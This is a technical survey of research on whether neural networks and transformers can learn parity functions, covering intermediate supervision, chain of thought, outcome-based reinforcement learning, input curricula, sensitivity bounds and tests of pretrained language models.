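The 5-bit result in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* comes from easier data. Each input is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so whenever the label changes, at least one of the altered bits must be one that the parity depends on. A network with three hidden layers learned the parity from such a sequence, training on one example at a time with ordinary squared loss.

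Within this range, the experiments show that standard training finds small hidden subsets too consistently for luck to explain, and that the time it takes depends strongly on k. They are much weaker evidence of exactly how fast that time grows.

Measurements at small n can make the problem look much easier than it is. One reason is that part of the training time may not depend on n. Suppose training takes 1,000 + 0.01·n⁴ steps, which is 1,100 steps at n = 10, 2,600 at n = 20 and 26,600 at n = 40. Fitting a power of n to the first two values gives an exponent of 1.2, and fitting the last two gives 3.4, although the true exponent for large n is 4. Barak and colleagues based their broadest comparison of architectures on only three values of n, and describe the resulting estimates as coarse.

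Selection can bias the estimates in the same direction. That comparison used the best of four learning rates and reported the time by which the fastest tenth of runs had finished. Runs that did not finish within 100,000 steps have no measured time, so the curves omit the hardest cases.

The theorems describe how the number of examples needed grows for large n, but they leave the constants unspecified. If learning takes n^(k−1) examples with a constant of 1, a parity of 3 bits out of 50 needs 2,500 examples and a parity of 10 bits out of 100 needs 10¹⁸. Processing 10¹⁸ examples at a billion per second would take about 32 years, so no experiment of this kind can check that figure directly.

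## Theorems and experiments on training with intermediate steps

There are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 hidden bits out of 64. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) trained a small network to compute the parity of 32 such bits. With end-to-end training, which uses only inputs and final answers, the network did no better than a constant output. When training also included the parities of smaller groups of the hidden bits as targets, which theorists call intermediate supervision, the same kind of network learned the function from 100,000 examples.

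### A four-bit parity in three steps

Suppose the input has eight bits, written as +1 and −1, and the hidden bits are 2, 3, 5 and 8. Their product splits into a tree of two-bit parities:

- x₉ = x₂x₃
- x₁₀ = x₅x₈
- x₁₁ = x₉x₁₀, the final answer

For the input (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1), x₉ is −1, x₁₀ is +1 and x₁₁ is −1.

Kim and Suzuki use a single-layer transformer, whose attention mechanism gives each position in a sequence a weighted average of the values at earlier positions. In their version, a fixed function such as 2z² − 1 then turns the average z of two bits into their product. Two equal bits average to +1 or −1, which gives +1, and two unequal bits average to 0, which gives −1. Training therefore only has to find which two positions each new position should read. The network writes x₉ and x₁₀, then reads them to produce x₁₁. This is a simple chain of thought, meaning intermediate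 text or symbols that a model writes before its answer.

Position 9 starts by giving equal weight to all eight inputs, so each weight aⱼ is 1/8. Multiply out 2(a₁x₁ + … + a₈x₈)² − 1 and drop every product of bits that averages to zero. The correlation between the output and the correct partial result, x₂x₃, is then

4·a₂·a₃.

The correlation starts at 1/16 and reaches 1 when a₂ and a₃ are both ½. No other weight appears in the formula, so the gradient identifies the right bits from the first step. Position 11 works the same way if the correct x₉ and x₁₀ are available, because its output has correlation 4·a₉·a₁₀ with the answer.

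Now suppose that training checks only x₁₁, and the network fills positions 9 and 10 by itself. The final output's correlation with the answer then starts at about 0.002, 33 times smaller than 1/16. That is still detectable, but the gap widens quickly as the problem grows. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, Bessel's inequality limits the typical end-to-end signal to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the gradient's scale. If training also checks the partial results, the task splits into 31 steps. Each step is a choice among at most 4,371 pairs of positions, and every starting correlation is at least 0.0004.

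### Bounds with and without the steps

Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient step is enough to learn parity under teacher forcing, where each position reads the correct earlier results during training instead of the network's own. For n input bits, this step needs slightly more than n² examples to keep the sampling error below about 1/n. Attention weights are exponentials of trained numbers, scaled to add up to 1, so one large step can move nearly all the weight onto the right two positions. After training, the network writes all k − 1 partial results without being given the correct earlier ones. Wies, Levine and Shashua had proved in 2022 that recurrent networks learn parity in polynomially many steps if training includes the partial results.

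The lower bound for end-to-end training extends the earlier bounds, which assume adversarial gradient errors, to finite samples. It applies when the model processes each example separately, its gradients have polynomial size, and the hidden subset contains a fixed share of the n bits. If the number of examples is exponential in n, even exponentially small errors make any polynomial number of steps useless.

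The proven gap is much narrower with polynomially many examples. Given n¹⁵ examples, for instance, end-to-end training needs more than about n steps, while training with partial results needs one. The lower bound is weaker for smaller samples because different parities then correlate by chance, so an adversary needs larger errors to hide the target.

Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spread to all later steps. Kim and Suzuki use a filter to address this. They run additional unlabeled random inputs through the network, and if the results at one level of the tree are nearly all −1, as they are before training, the filter sets everything after that level to zero. The levels then train one after another, and log₂ k updates are enough (five for a 32-bit parity). In this proof, they also round the weights to whole numbers after every update.

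In their experiments, Kim and Suzuki used 64-bit inputs, small learning rates and parities of 8, 16 and 32 bits. On the 32-bit parity, the network succeeded with either teacher forcing or the filter. When it had partial results but neither aid, its loss on the partial results fell for a while, but then training became unstable and the final answer never improved. End-to-end training failed even when the network had several layers instead of one layer used repeatedly.

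These results depend heavily on the network's design. Attention uses only positions, not their contents, and the function that multiplies two bits is fixed in advance. The theorems show that the network can learn to find the right positions, which is the hard part of learning a hidden parity, but not that it could also learn to compute XOR.

### Absorbing the steps into the layers

Writing out k − 1 partial results takes time whenever someone uses the model. Deng and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 called implicit chain of thought, which removes the written steps one by one during training until the model answers directly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a version of this works for parity. Their version removes a whole level of the tree at a time, so a 16-bit parity takes 4 stages instead of 15:

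1. The input includes all the partial results.
2. Zeros replace the eight products of two bits.
3. Zeros also replace the four products of four bits.
4. Zeros also replace the two products of eight bits, so the network has to produce the answer from the input bits alone.

The network has log₂ k layers, and each stage trains one of them. By the time the products of two bits disappear from the input, the first layer can compute them, and the second layer learns to combine them. Each stage takes a single update on slightly more than n² fresh examples. After the last stage, the network computes the parity in one pass, with an exponentially small error.

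In an unmodified transformer, a position that gives equal weight to many random bits would get an average close to 0. The fixed function would turn that into −1, so almost every position would soon hold the same value. Huang and colleagues prevent this with gates that let each layer write only to the positions for its own level of the tree. They set these gates by hand, along with a mask that stops positions from reading their own level or higher ones. The gates and mask contain the shape of the tree but not the hidden subset.

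In their experiment, a four-layer network learned a parity of 16 out of 30 bits, chosen from 145 million possible subsets, with 100% accuracy on new inputs. The loss jumped whenever training removed a level of written steps from the input, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. In the trained network, each layer's attention concentrated on the correct pairs. The final network computes the parity in one pass without written steps, so a four-layer network can represent the solution, and the staged training let gradient descent find it.

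### Labels for partial results, without a written chain

A chain of thought provides more training targets and lets the network use its own earlier outputs as inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by training four-layer transformers from random weights to compute the parity of all the input bits, for inputs of 8 to 256 bits.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
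| Writes the running parity after each bit, then the answer | 100% at every length |
| Answers in one pass, with the running parity as a target at every position | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| Answers in one pass, with the final answer as the only target | 66% at 8 bits, 50% at greater lengths |

Networks trained with meaningless filler symbols in place of the chain did no better than those trained on the final answer alone. So for parity, having the partial results as targets matters most, and the network does not have to write them down.

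He and colleagues found the same pattern inside a larger problem, multiplying a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, and the product is odd only when an odd number of the factors are odd. One-pass networks trained to predict the running products learned this parity in 21 of 30 runs. Networks trained to predict only the final parity stayed at 48% to 50% accuracy for sequences of 16 to 64 rearrangements, and extending training to 120,000 steps did not help.

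For other functions, no amount of supervision can replace the chain, because a single pass lacks the computing power. One example is the exact product of n permutations drawn from the 60 even permutations of five items. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute this product in one pass for every n. In experiments, one-pass networks trained with running products as targets failed at 16 factors with two layers and at 64 factors with four. Networks that wrote out the running product solved every length tested, up to 128. Parity doesn't require the chain's extra computing power, because a single pass can count the ones.

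### How error bounds grow with length

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) address the same question by analysing the number of training examples instead of the gradient. They study an idealised learner that fits the training set exactly and is biased towards small weights and low sharpness. Sharpness is how much the loss rises under small random changes to the weights.

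A hand-built transformer averages the relevant bits and applies a zigzag function to the result. With D relevant bits, changing one bit moves the average by 1/D, so a larger D requires a steeper zigzag, which makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights. This sensitivity, called sharpness, grows at most in proportion to D³. If the learner finds weights that are no larger than the hand-built ones and have no greater sharpness, its error on new inputs has a known upper bound.

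Without a chain, the parity of T bits has D = T, and the bound grows exponentially with T. With a chain, each step combines only two bits, so D = 2 for any T. The final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, so the total error is at most T times the error of one step. The chain bound therefore grows linearly with T, apart from some terms in the one-step bound that also depend on T.

Both results are upper bounds, and a large upper bound does not prove a large error. They also don't show whether SGD finds the weights that the idealised learner would choose. Lintilhac and Shaikh's experiments are at least consistent with the bounds. They trained transformers on weighted sums of parities. The highest degree at which training converged was five bits per parity, and training at that degree took many times longer than at lower degrees.

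### Whether training can discover the steps

Everything so far depends on someone supplying the partial results. Reinforcement learning might avoid this if the reward depends only on the final answer. The model generates its own chains of steps, and training makes the chains with higher rewards more likely.

Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, prove that this does not work for a hidden parity p(x). Suppose the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let f(x) be the average of the answers that the model gives on input x. The expected reward is

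E[f(x)·p(x)],

so its slope for any weight is the correlation between the parity and the rate at which f changes. This is the same quantity as in supervised training, so Bessel's inequality limits it in the same way, whatever the model writes before its answer.

Rewards for individual steps change this completely. Lyu and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer on the same tree of two-bit parities and compare four kinds of training:

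| Training | Feedback | Updates for a 32-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, reward for every step | Whether each step follows from the previous one as the model wrote it | 1 |
| Supervised, with teacher forcing | Correct steps, with correct earlier steps as input | 1 |
| Supervised, without teacher forcing | Correct steps, with the model's own earlier steps as input | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the final answer | Final answer only | Signal too small to use |

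In the eight-bit example, the untrained model fills positions 9 and 10 more or less at random. When each step is rewarded, position 11 gets credit for multiplying whatever values are there, so it can learn which positions to read even while those values are wrong. In supervised training without teacher forcing, the target for position 11 is always x₂x₃x₅x₈, which is unrelated to the random values, so position 11 cannot learn until positions 9 and 10 are right.

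Lyu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning also proceeds step by step if the rewards are based on the true partial results. The form of the feedback therefore matters more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Their analysis also covers ANDs and ORs of hidden bits.

On some other tasks, rewards for final answers are enough. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, along with a starting point on one chain. The model has to name the last point of that chain. It may write down other points first, but it earns a reward only if its final answer is correct.

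The theorem's guarantee depends on how many training examples start near the end. If a fixed share c of them start within a fixed distance of the end, training takes time proportional to n²/(cε²) to reach a model that moves one link forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. This model also solves longer examples than it saw in training. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n links from the end, training hardly changes the model's behaviour for a time exponential in n.

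The reason is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward gives no information about its earlier moves. If the model has a 90% chance of avoiding a jump at each step, it completes a three-step walk without jumping 73% of the time, but a 100-step walk only about three times in 100,000. Short examples therefore give useful rewards often, and the model learns from them the same move it must make in long examples.

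The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer that already moves forward more often than backward. It also assumes that no training examples have intermediate lengths, a requirement that Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect is only an artefact of the proof. They found the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of equations with rewards for final answers. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems did not work either.

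Unlike hidden parity, the puzzle lists every link in its input, so the model has to learn a procedure but no hidden information. Hidden parity with uniformly random inputs has no short examples, since every input involves all the hidden bits.

### Inputs that reveal the hidden bits

Changing the distribution of the inputs can create easy examples. Suppose each bit is −1 with probability q, so that its average is μ = 1 − 2q. Take the average of label times bit, and subtract the product of their separate averages. For a hidden bit this leaves

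μ^(k−1)·(1 − μ²),

and for any other bit it leaves exactly zero. With n = 100, k = 50 and q = 0.01, the value for a hidden bit is about 0.015, compared with a typical signal of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ under uniform inputs.

A network trained on sparse inputs, which contain few −1s, may fail on uniformly random ones. A curriculum addresses this by changing the input distribution during training. *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* (Larue, Dufrène and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, which is sparse inputs first and then uniform ones. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) proves that a suitable choice of two or more input distributions greatly reduces the computation SGD needs to learn k-bit parities.

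Part of this benefit could come from including easier examples. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning* (2023) isolates the effect of order. It proves that a standard network can learn a parity if it sees certain examples first, but not if it sees the same examples in random order over the same number of steps. Its experiments suggest that order also matters for other functions with large leaps.

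An earlier result, in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), uses an input distribution that depends on the hidden subset. Some inputs are uniformly random, and in the rest all the hidden bits have the same value. If the number of hidden bits is odd, their product equals that common value, so each hidden bit alone predicts the label on these inputs. The gradient is then large for the hidden bits and negligible for the others. However, these inputs reveal the subset even without labels, because the hidden bits always agree on them.

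### Units that multiply

Larue and colleagues combine sparse inputs with a unit designed for parity. It multiplies where an ordinary unit adds. With bits written as 0 and 1, its output is

½·[1 − (1 − 2w₁x₁)(1 − 2w₂x₂)…(1 − 2wₙxₙ)].

If every hidden bit has weight 1 and every other bit has weight 0, each hidden bit that is on contributes a factor of −1, and the output is exactly the parity.

On an input with a single 1, at position i, all the other factors equal 1 and the output is wᵢ. The label is 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, so the squared loss is (wᵢ − 1)² or wᵢ². Each of these losses has a single minimum and depends on only one weight. On dense inputs, however, the gradient can nearly vanish. If all the weights are 0.25, each active bit contributes a factor of ½, so 50 active bits shrink the product to about 10⁻¹⁵.

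Inputs with exactly one active bit are rare in practice, so Larue and colleagues turn each bit on independently with probability 1/n. About 37% of inputs then have one active bit, 37% have none and 26% two or more. They prove that gradient descent still brings the weights close to the right values if the learning rate is small enough. They also tested the method on inputs of up to 100,000 bits and found that training time grew polynomially with n. Sparse inputs like these occur naturally in error correction, where a decoder handles a small number of flipped bits.

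Sparse inputs make it possible to find the hidden bits, which would remain exponentially hard for the multiplying unit under uniform inputs. The unit ensures that what is learned from sparse inputs also holds on all other inputs. For example, an ordinary network that learns XOR from only 10 and 01, both labelled 1, could output 1 for every input. The multiplying unit fits both examples only if both weights are 1, and it then also gives the right answer on 00 and 11.

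### What the helper has to know

The parity of all the input bits and the puzzle with two chains have no secret component, so anyone who understands either task can work out the partial results from the input. A helper who provides these results therefore shows only how to reach the answer.

When the subset is hidden, a helper must know that bits 2 and 3 belong to it before labelling examples with x₂x₃, and these labels reveal the subset. For 32 hidden bits out of 64, the lowest level of the tree has 16 two-bit parities, each with 2,016 candidate pairs. Testing every candidate on about 25 examples is almost always enough to identify all 16 pairs. The partial results that Kim and Suzuki, Huang and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues use therefore supply the subset in small pieces. Gradient descent still has to find each piece, but each search is easy.

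Sparse inputs require less of the helper, who needs correct labels for them but does not have to know the subset. Ordinary data would not contain such inputs. For example, a uniformly random 64-bit string has exactly one active bit with probability 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

A program could also produce the partial results from ordinary examples if the labels have no noise. Gaussian elimination finds the subset from about 74 examples of 64 bits, and the program can then write out the partial results for as many training examples as the network needs. If learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient program can do this with noisy labels, because correct partial results would reveal the subset. They would have to come from someone who already knows the subset.

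## Tests on transformers and deployed language models

A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers. Theorists disagree about which functions it can compute in one pass, because they simplify the transformer in different ways. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, worked out what seven theories imply about the same 19 tasks, then trained transformers on those tasks. Six of the theories concern expressivity, or which functions a transformer can compute. The seventh concerns what training can find, and uses sensitivity, a measure of how often flipping one input bit changes the answer.

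### Seven theories and 19 tasks

The tasks include majority votes, parity, binary addition, matching nested brackets, looking up the item at a given position, and finding a route through a graph. Altabaa and colleagues tested learning with a single design, a transformer with four layers and roughly three million weights. They varied the input size from 8 to 256 and the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536, with five random seeds for each setting. Every run took 2,048 steps with batches of 256 examples.

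They graded a task as easy if at least one run at size 256 scored 90% or more on new inputs. For most tasks, the best constant answer scores 0% on their scale and a perfect network scores 100%, so on parity a score of 90% means 95% of the answers are correct. The table shows how many predictions matched these grades. The sensitivity theory applies to only nine of the tasks.

| Theory | Simplified picture of a transformer | Prediction for parity | Correct "easy" predictions | Correct "hard" predictions |
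|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks one earlier position | Hard | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Hard | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with threshold gates added | Easy | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions meeting a condition | Hard | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| MPC | Many machines that exchange short messages in rounds | Easy | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
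| BAPO | Little information can pass from the start of the input to the rest | Easy | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | Functions that depend on most bits at once have fragile solutions | Hard | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |

In total, 34 of the 40 predictions that a task would be hard were correct, but only 47 of the 83 predictions that a task would be easy were. Eleven of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so calling every task hard would have been right 58% of the time.

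Predictions that a task is easy are less reliable than predictions that it is hard. Some are based on a network that a theorist built by hand, which training may never produce. Others are based only on a loose upper bound that doesn't rule the task out. The test also favours predictions that a task is hard, because it counts a network that needed more than 2,048 steps as a failure.

Some predictions of hardness failed because the theories left out real attention's ability to average over many positions. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO imply that majority is hard because their attention heads cannot add up information from the whole input, but the transformers learned majority even with 256 bits.

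### Parity in small transformers

The theories based on star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP correctly imply that parity is hard, because under them no single transformer can compute it at every input length. That limit does not explain the experiment, in which the trained networks already failed at 8 bits. With 65,536 training examples, the five networks gave correct answers on only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of those examples.

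There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so the network saw each one about 2,048 times during a run, and a failure to generalise cannot explain its errors. The network was also large enough, because a single transformer layer can compute parity from the average of the bits. That leaves optimisation error, as Altabaa and colleagues also conclude.

This failure may depend on the training budget. All the runs used the same learning rate and stopped after 2,048 steps. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reports 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits with a different set-up, so ordinary training can find such solutions at least sometimes.

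Altabaa and colleagues also tested parities of two or three hidden bits. They rated this task as easy, but with 64 or more input bits, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size. The networks failed when each input specified its own bit positions, because they had to look up the right bits before combining them.

On another task, the transformers had to determine whether a list of links in a graph contained a particular link. They failed when training used only the final answer. They succeeded at every size except 128 when the question came before the list and training also labelled each link as a match or not. The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn the task, but it does not separate the effects of input order and supervision because both changed at once.

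### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

The sensitivity of a function on an input is the number of bits that, when flipped one at a time, change the output. Its average over all inputs is the average sensitivity. For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3. Majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5, because no single flip changes the majority in 000 or 111, and two of the three flips change it in each of the other six strings. For n bits, the average sensitivity of parity is n, that of majority is on the order of √n, and that of a function that copies the first bit is 1.

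Hahn and Rofin argue that transformers can compute highly sensitive functions only with finely balanced weights. If attention averages over n bits, flipping one bit shifts the average by about 1/n, and the network has to amplify that small shift into a different answer. Large weights can do this. So can layer normalisation, a standard step that divides the values at each position by their standard deviation. If the values are almost equal, this division greatly magnifies the differences between them. Hahn and Rofin prove that

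C × average squared amplification ≥ average sensitivity / √(n·log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of attention heads in a layer and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more amplification. For majority it does not grow.

Strong amplification needs values that almost cancel, and a small random change to the weights usually spoils the cancellation. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. They prove that for a wide enough transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about

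average sensitivity / n,

however small the distance. For parity this is about 1, which is also the squared loss of a network that always outputs 0. For majority the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In their experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for three other functions, which were majority, the first bit, and the average of all the bits. In the 25-bit parity runs, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. When a transformer wrote out the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. Each step in that setup depends on only two values, the next bit and the parity so far.

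The theorem is limited to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can read the whole input, whereas positions in most language models can read only what comes before them. It describes the solutions but not the path training takes, so it gives no estimate of training time.

Average sensitivity also does not reflect the difficulty of finding which bits a parity depends on. A parity of 10 bits out of 10,000 has an average sensitivity of only 10, so it is not hard under this theory, although it is hard under the statistical query bounds. The theory is more useful for the parity of all the bits, where no search is needed because every bit counts.

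### How rarely random weights compute parity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, ask how likely random starting weights are to compute a given function. Implementations of layer normalisation usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If a transformer includes this constant and its weights are bounded, flipping one input bit changes the output by an amount at most proportional to 1/N, where N is the input length. Such a transformer therefore cannot keep a fixed margin between its "yes" and "no" outputs at every length unless it gives the same answer to all long inputs.

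Their main theorem removes the constant, which allows unlimited amplification. For weights drawn at random from a bounded region, they prove that with probability 1 and for all sufficiently large N, there are at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N on which no single flip changes the answer. Here D is the width of the transformer and L its number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so random weights almost surely fail to compute it on long inputs. The same holds for sparse parities and for the function that copies the first bit.

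The theorem applies only when N is sufficiently large. With a width of 256 and four layers, the exponent is about 26.9, and the formula exceeds the total number of strings, 2^N, until N reaches 207. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a transformer of that size fails on 8 bits.

Kövér and colleagues analyse random initial weights but do not track gradient descent, which can reach solutions that a random start almost never hits. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight whose correct value is 1, a random starting weight equals 1 with probability zero, yet gradient descent moves steadily towards it. Kövér and colleagues also confirm that transformers learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, even though the theorem covers that function.

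They connect initial weights to training by an analogy with Bayesian inference, in which a set of weights with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian, but their experiments give some indirect support. Trained transformers kept a bias towards low sensitivity, and those trained on parity did not become as sensitive as parity requires.

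### Multiplying four-digit numbers

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure on a task other than parity. A two-layer transformer, trained from random weights on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, even on its training examples. Neither training for longer nor using 12 layers helped.

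To see what the network has to learn, take 12 × 34 and work from the lowest digit:

- 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8.
- 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4.

In 12 × 34 = 408, the running sums from right to left are 8, 10 and 4. Each sum determines its digit of the answer and the next carry. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products of digits and a carry, which itself depends on six earlier products.

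The transformer learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the other four. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and found that the middle digits of the output did not depend on the input digits in the right way. They attribute the failure to training settling in a local optimum that lacks these long-range dependencies. The flat loss shows that training stalled, but this could have happened at either a local minimum or a nearly flat saddle point.

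Two changes to training each fixed the failure. Implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes written working during training, raised accuracy to 100%. Training two attention heads to predict the running sum at each output digit, without any written working, gave 99%. The two-layer network could therefore represent multiplication all along. As in the theorems on training with intermediate steps, adding targets for partial results was enough for training to find the solution.

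The network trained with written working organised the calculation as a tree. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions. Its second layer then retrieved the results needed for each output digit.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that long multiplication needs distant information only if the numbers form a single line of digits. Wei lays out the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where every step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits in tests without a mistake.

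Wei's network also learned from the correct result of each step, so its success does not show that the layout alone would be enough. Transformers trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly, but errors built up when they repeated the steps on larger grids. Layout, architecture and supervision all seem to matter.

The failure depends on how the model is trained. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with two billion weights reached 95% accuracy. Wei describes another project that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining several changes, such as reversing the digits and starting with shorter numbers.

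### Pretrained language models on parity

Altabaa and colleagues also gave their tasks to five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The parity prompt explained the rule, showed three solved 12-bit examples and asked for the parity of a new string. The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning. On 128-bit strings, none reached 95% accuracy, the threshold for solving the task.

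GPT-5 passed this threshold when Altabaa and colleagues allowed it a medium amount of reasoning. It then solved most of the tasks up to the largest size. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one of the look-up tasks. Some of the addition failures occurred because the model ran out of space for its answer.

This experiment tests whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, not whether it can find a hidden subset, because the prompt stated the rule and the parity covered all the bits. Altabaa and colleagues left out the tasks with hidden positions because a few examples in a prompt would not be enough to identify those positions.

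### Solving a hidden parity with equations or code

A language model can solve a hidden parity without having learned any parity in its weights. Given enough noiseless examples, it could carry out Gaussian elimination in its written working, or write a program that does so. Its weights need to contain only a general method, and the hidden subset appears in the working or in the program's output. For 100 bits, elimination takes many written steps but is trivial for a program.

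*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this approach. A pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, receives labelled examples and proposes short programs that might explain them. A separate system runs each program and keeps the one with the fewest errors on examples set aside for checking.

With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule for several versions of parity and for tasks such as recognising prime numbers. The programs usually worked on inputs much longer than those in the examples. Transformers trained by SGD on the same tasks often fitted the training examples but did not generalise reliably. Fine-tuned pretrained models had the same problem, as did pretrained models asked to answer directly from examples in their prompts.

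Singhal and colleagues rely on the language model to make plausible proposals, which helps most when the rule has a short description, such as "the parity of all the bits". Specifying a random subset of 10 out of 100 input bits takes about 44 bits of information, which general knowledge of programs doesn't provide, so the model would have to work out the subset from the examples.

Other work from 2026 uses much smaller problems. Sutro Group's *Sparse Parity* (2026) compares methods for finding 3 hidden bits among 20. Gaussian elimination ranked first, with 100% accuracy in about half a millisecond. Keating (2026) worked on the same problem with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in *Sutro Group Challenge #3*. cybertronai's *Research Eval Environment* lets an AI agent choose among ready-made methods, including Gaussian elimination, and scores it on how few resources it uses to solve the task.

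There are only 1,140 ways to choose 3 bits out of 20, so a program can try them all. An agent that picks Gaussian elimination from a list also does not have to come up with the method itself. A more demanding test would hide a subset with too many possibilities to search exhaustively, such as 50 bits out of 100, and give the model only labelled examples and a way to run code. Success would still depend on clean labels, because running code does not make learning parity with noise any easier.

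### What deployed models can show when their training data are unknown

If a deployed model answers parity questions correctly in a single pass, its weights can compute parity for inputs of that length, but gradient descent may not have learned parity from inputs and final answers alone. The training data may have contained running parities, worked solutions or programs, all of which can act as intermediate supervision. A commercial system may also call a calculator or run code without showing it. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility for multiplication.

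Failures are just as hard to interpret. The five language models failed to compute majority on long inputs, but small transformers trained on that task learned it, so the architecture alone cannot explain the failure. The models may have seen few examples of the task in training, or the way they split text into tokens may have made the bits hard to count.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative because the weights and training data stay the same. GPT-5's improvement on parity shows that intermediate steps help it compute the answer, but not how it learned to take those steps.

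Even if testers do not know the training data, they can also draw a new hidden subset at random after training has ended, so that the model cannot have memorised it and must find it from the examples in the prompt. A high success rate on large subsets would show that the model has a method for finding parities. To find out whether gradient descent could have learned that method without worked examples, researchers would have to train a model on data they control.

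## Whether scaling approaches the best small network or the best learnable one

Loss falls as developers train larger networks for longer. It could be approaching the lowest loss that any network of the given size can achieve, or a higher value set by what training can find. The three optima form an inequality:

L_Bayes ≤ L\*(s) ≤ L_A(s, t).

L_Bayes is the Bayes-optimal loss, and L\*(s) is the compute-bounded optimum for networks of size s. L_A(s, t) is the expected loss of the network of size s that training procedure A returns after t steps. The learnability-bounded optimum is the lowest value of L_A(s, t) within a given budget. Larger networks can shrink the gap between L_Bayes and L\*(s), but the gap between L\*(s) and the learnability-bounded optimum may remain.

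### A parity with noisy labels

In a noisy parity task, each label is the parity of a hidden set of k of the n input bits, flipped with probability 10%. A predictor that gives the actual label a probability of q loses log₂(1/q) bits of information. The best predictor computes the parity and gives it a probability of 90%. It loses 0.15 bits when the label is not flipped and 3.32 bits when it is, or 0.47 bits on average.

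A network with k + 1 ReLUs can do this, because it computes the parity exactly and only has to rescale its output. L_Bayes and L\*(s) are therefore both 0.47 bits. A network that has learned nothing about the parity minimizes its loss by assigning each label a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of exactly 1 bit.

In gradient training, the loss starts near 1 bit and stays there for a long time. The flipped labels multiply every correlation between label and input by 0.8, so detecting the same signal takes about 1.6 times as many examples as with clean labels. If a clean parity takes about n^(k−1) examples, as Abbe and colleagues conjecture, a noisy parity of 10 bits out of 100 takes about 10¹⁸. Early progress barely changes the loss, since a network that gets the parity right 51% of the time can lower its loss only to 0.9998 bits.

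For large n and k = n/2, the values in bits are:

| Labels | L_Bayes | L\*(s) with k + 1 hidden units | Best efficient learner known | Ordinary gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 1 |
| 10% flipped | 0.47 | 0.47 | About 1 | About 1 |

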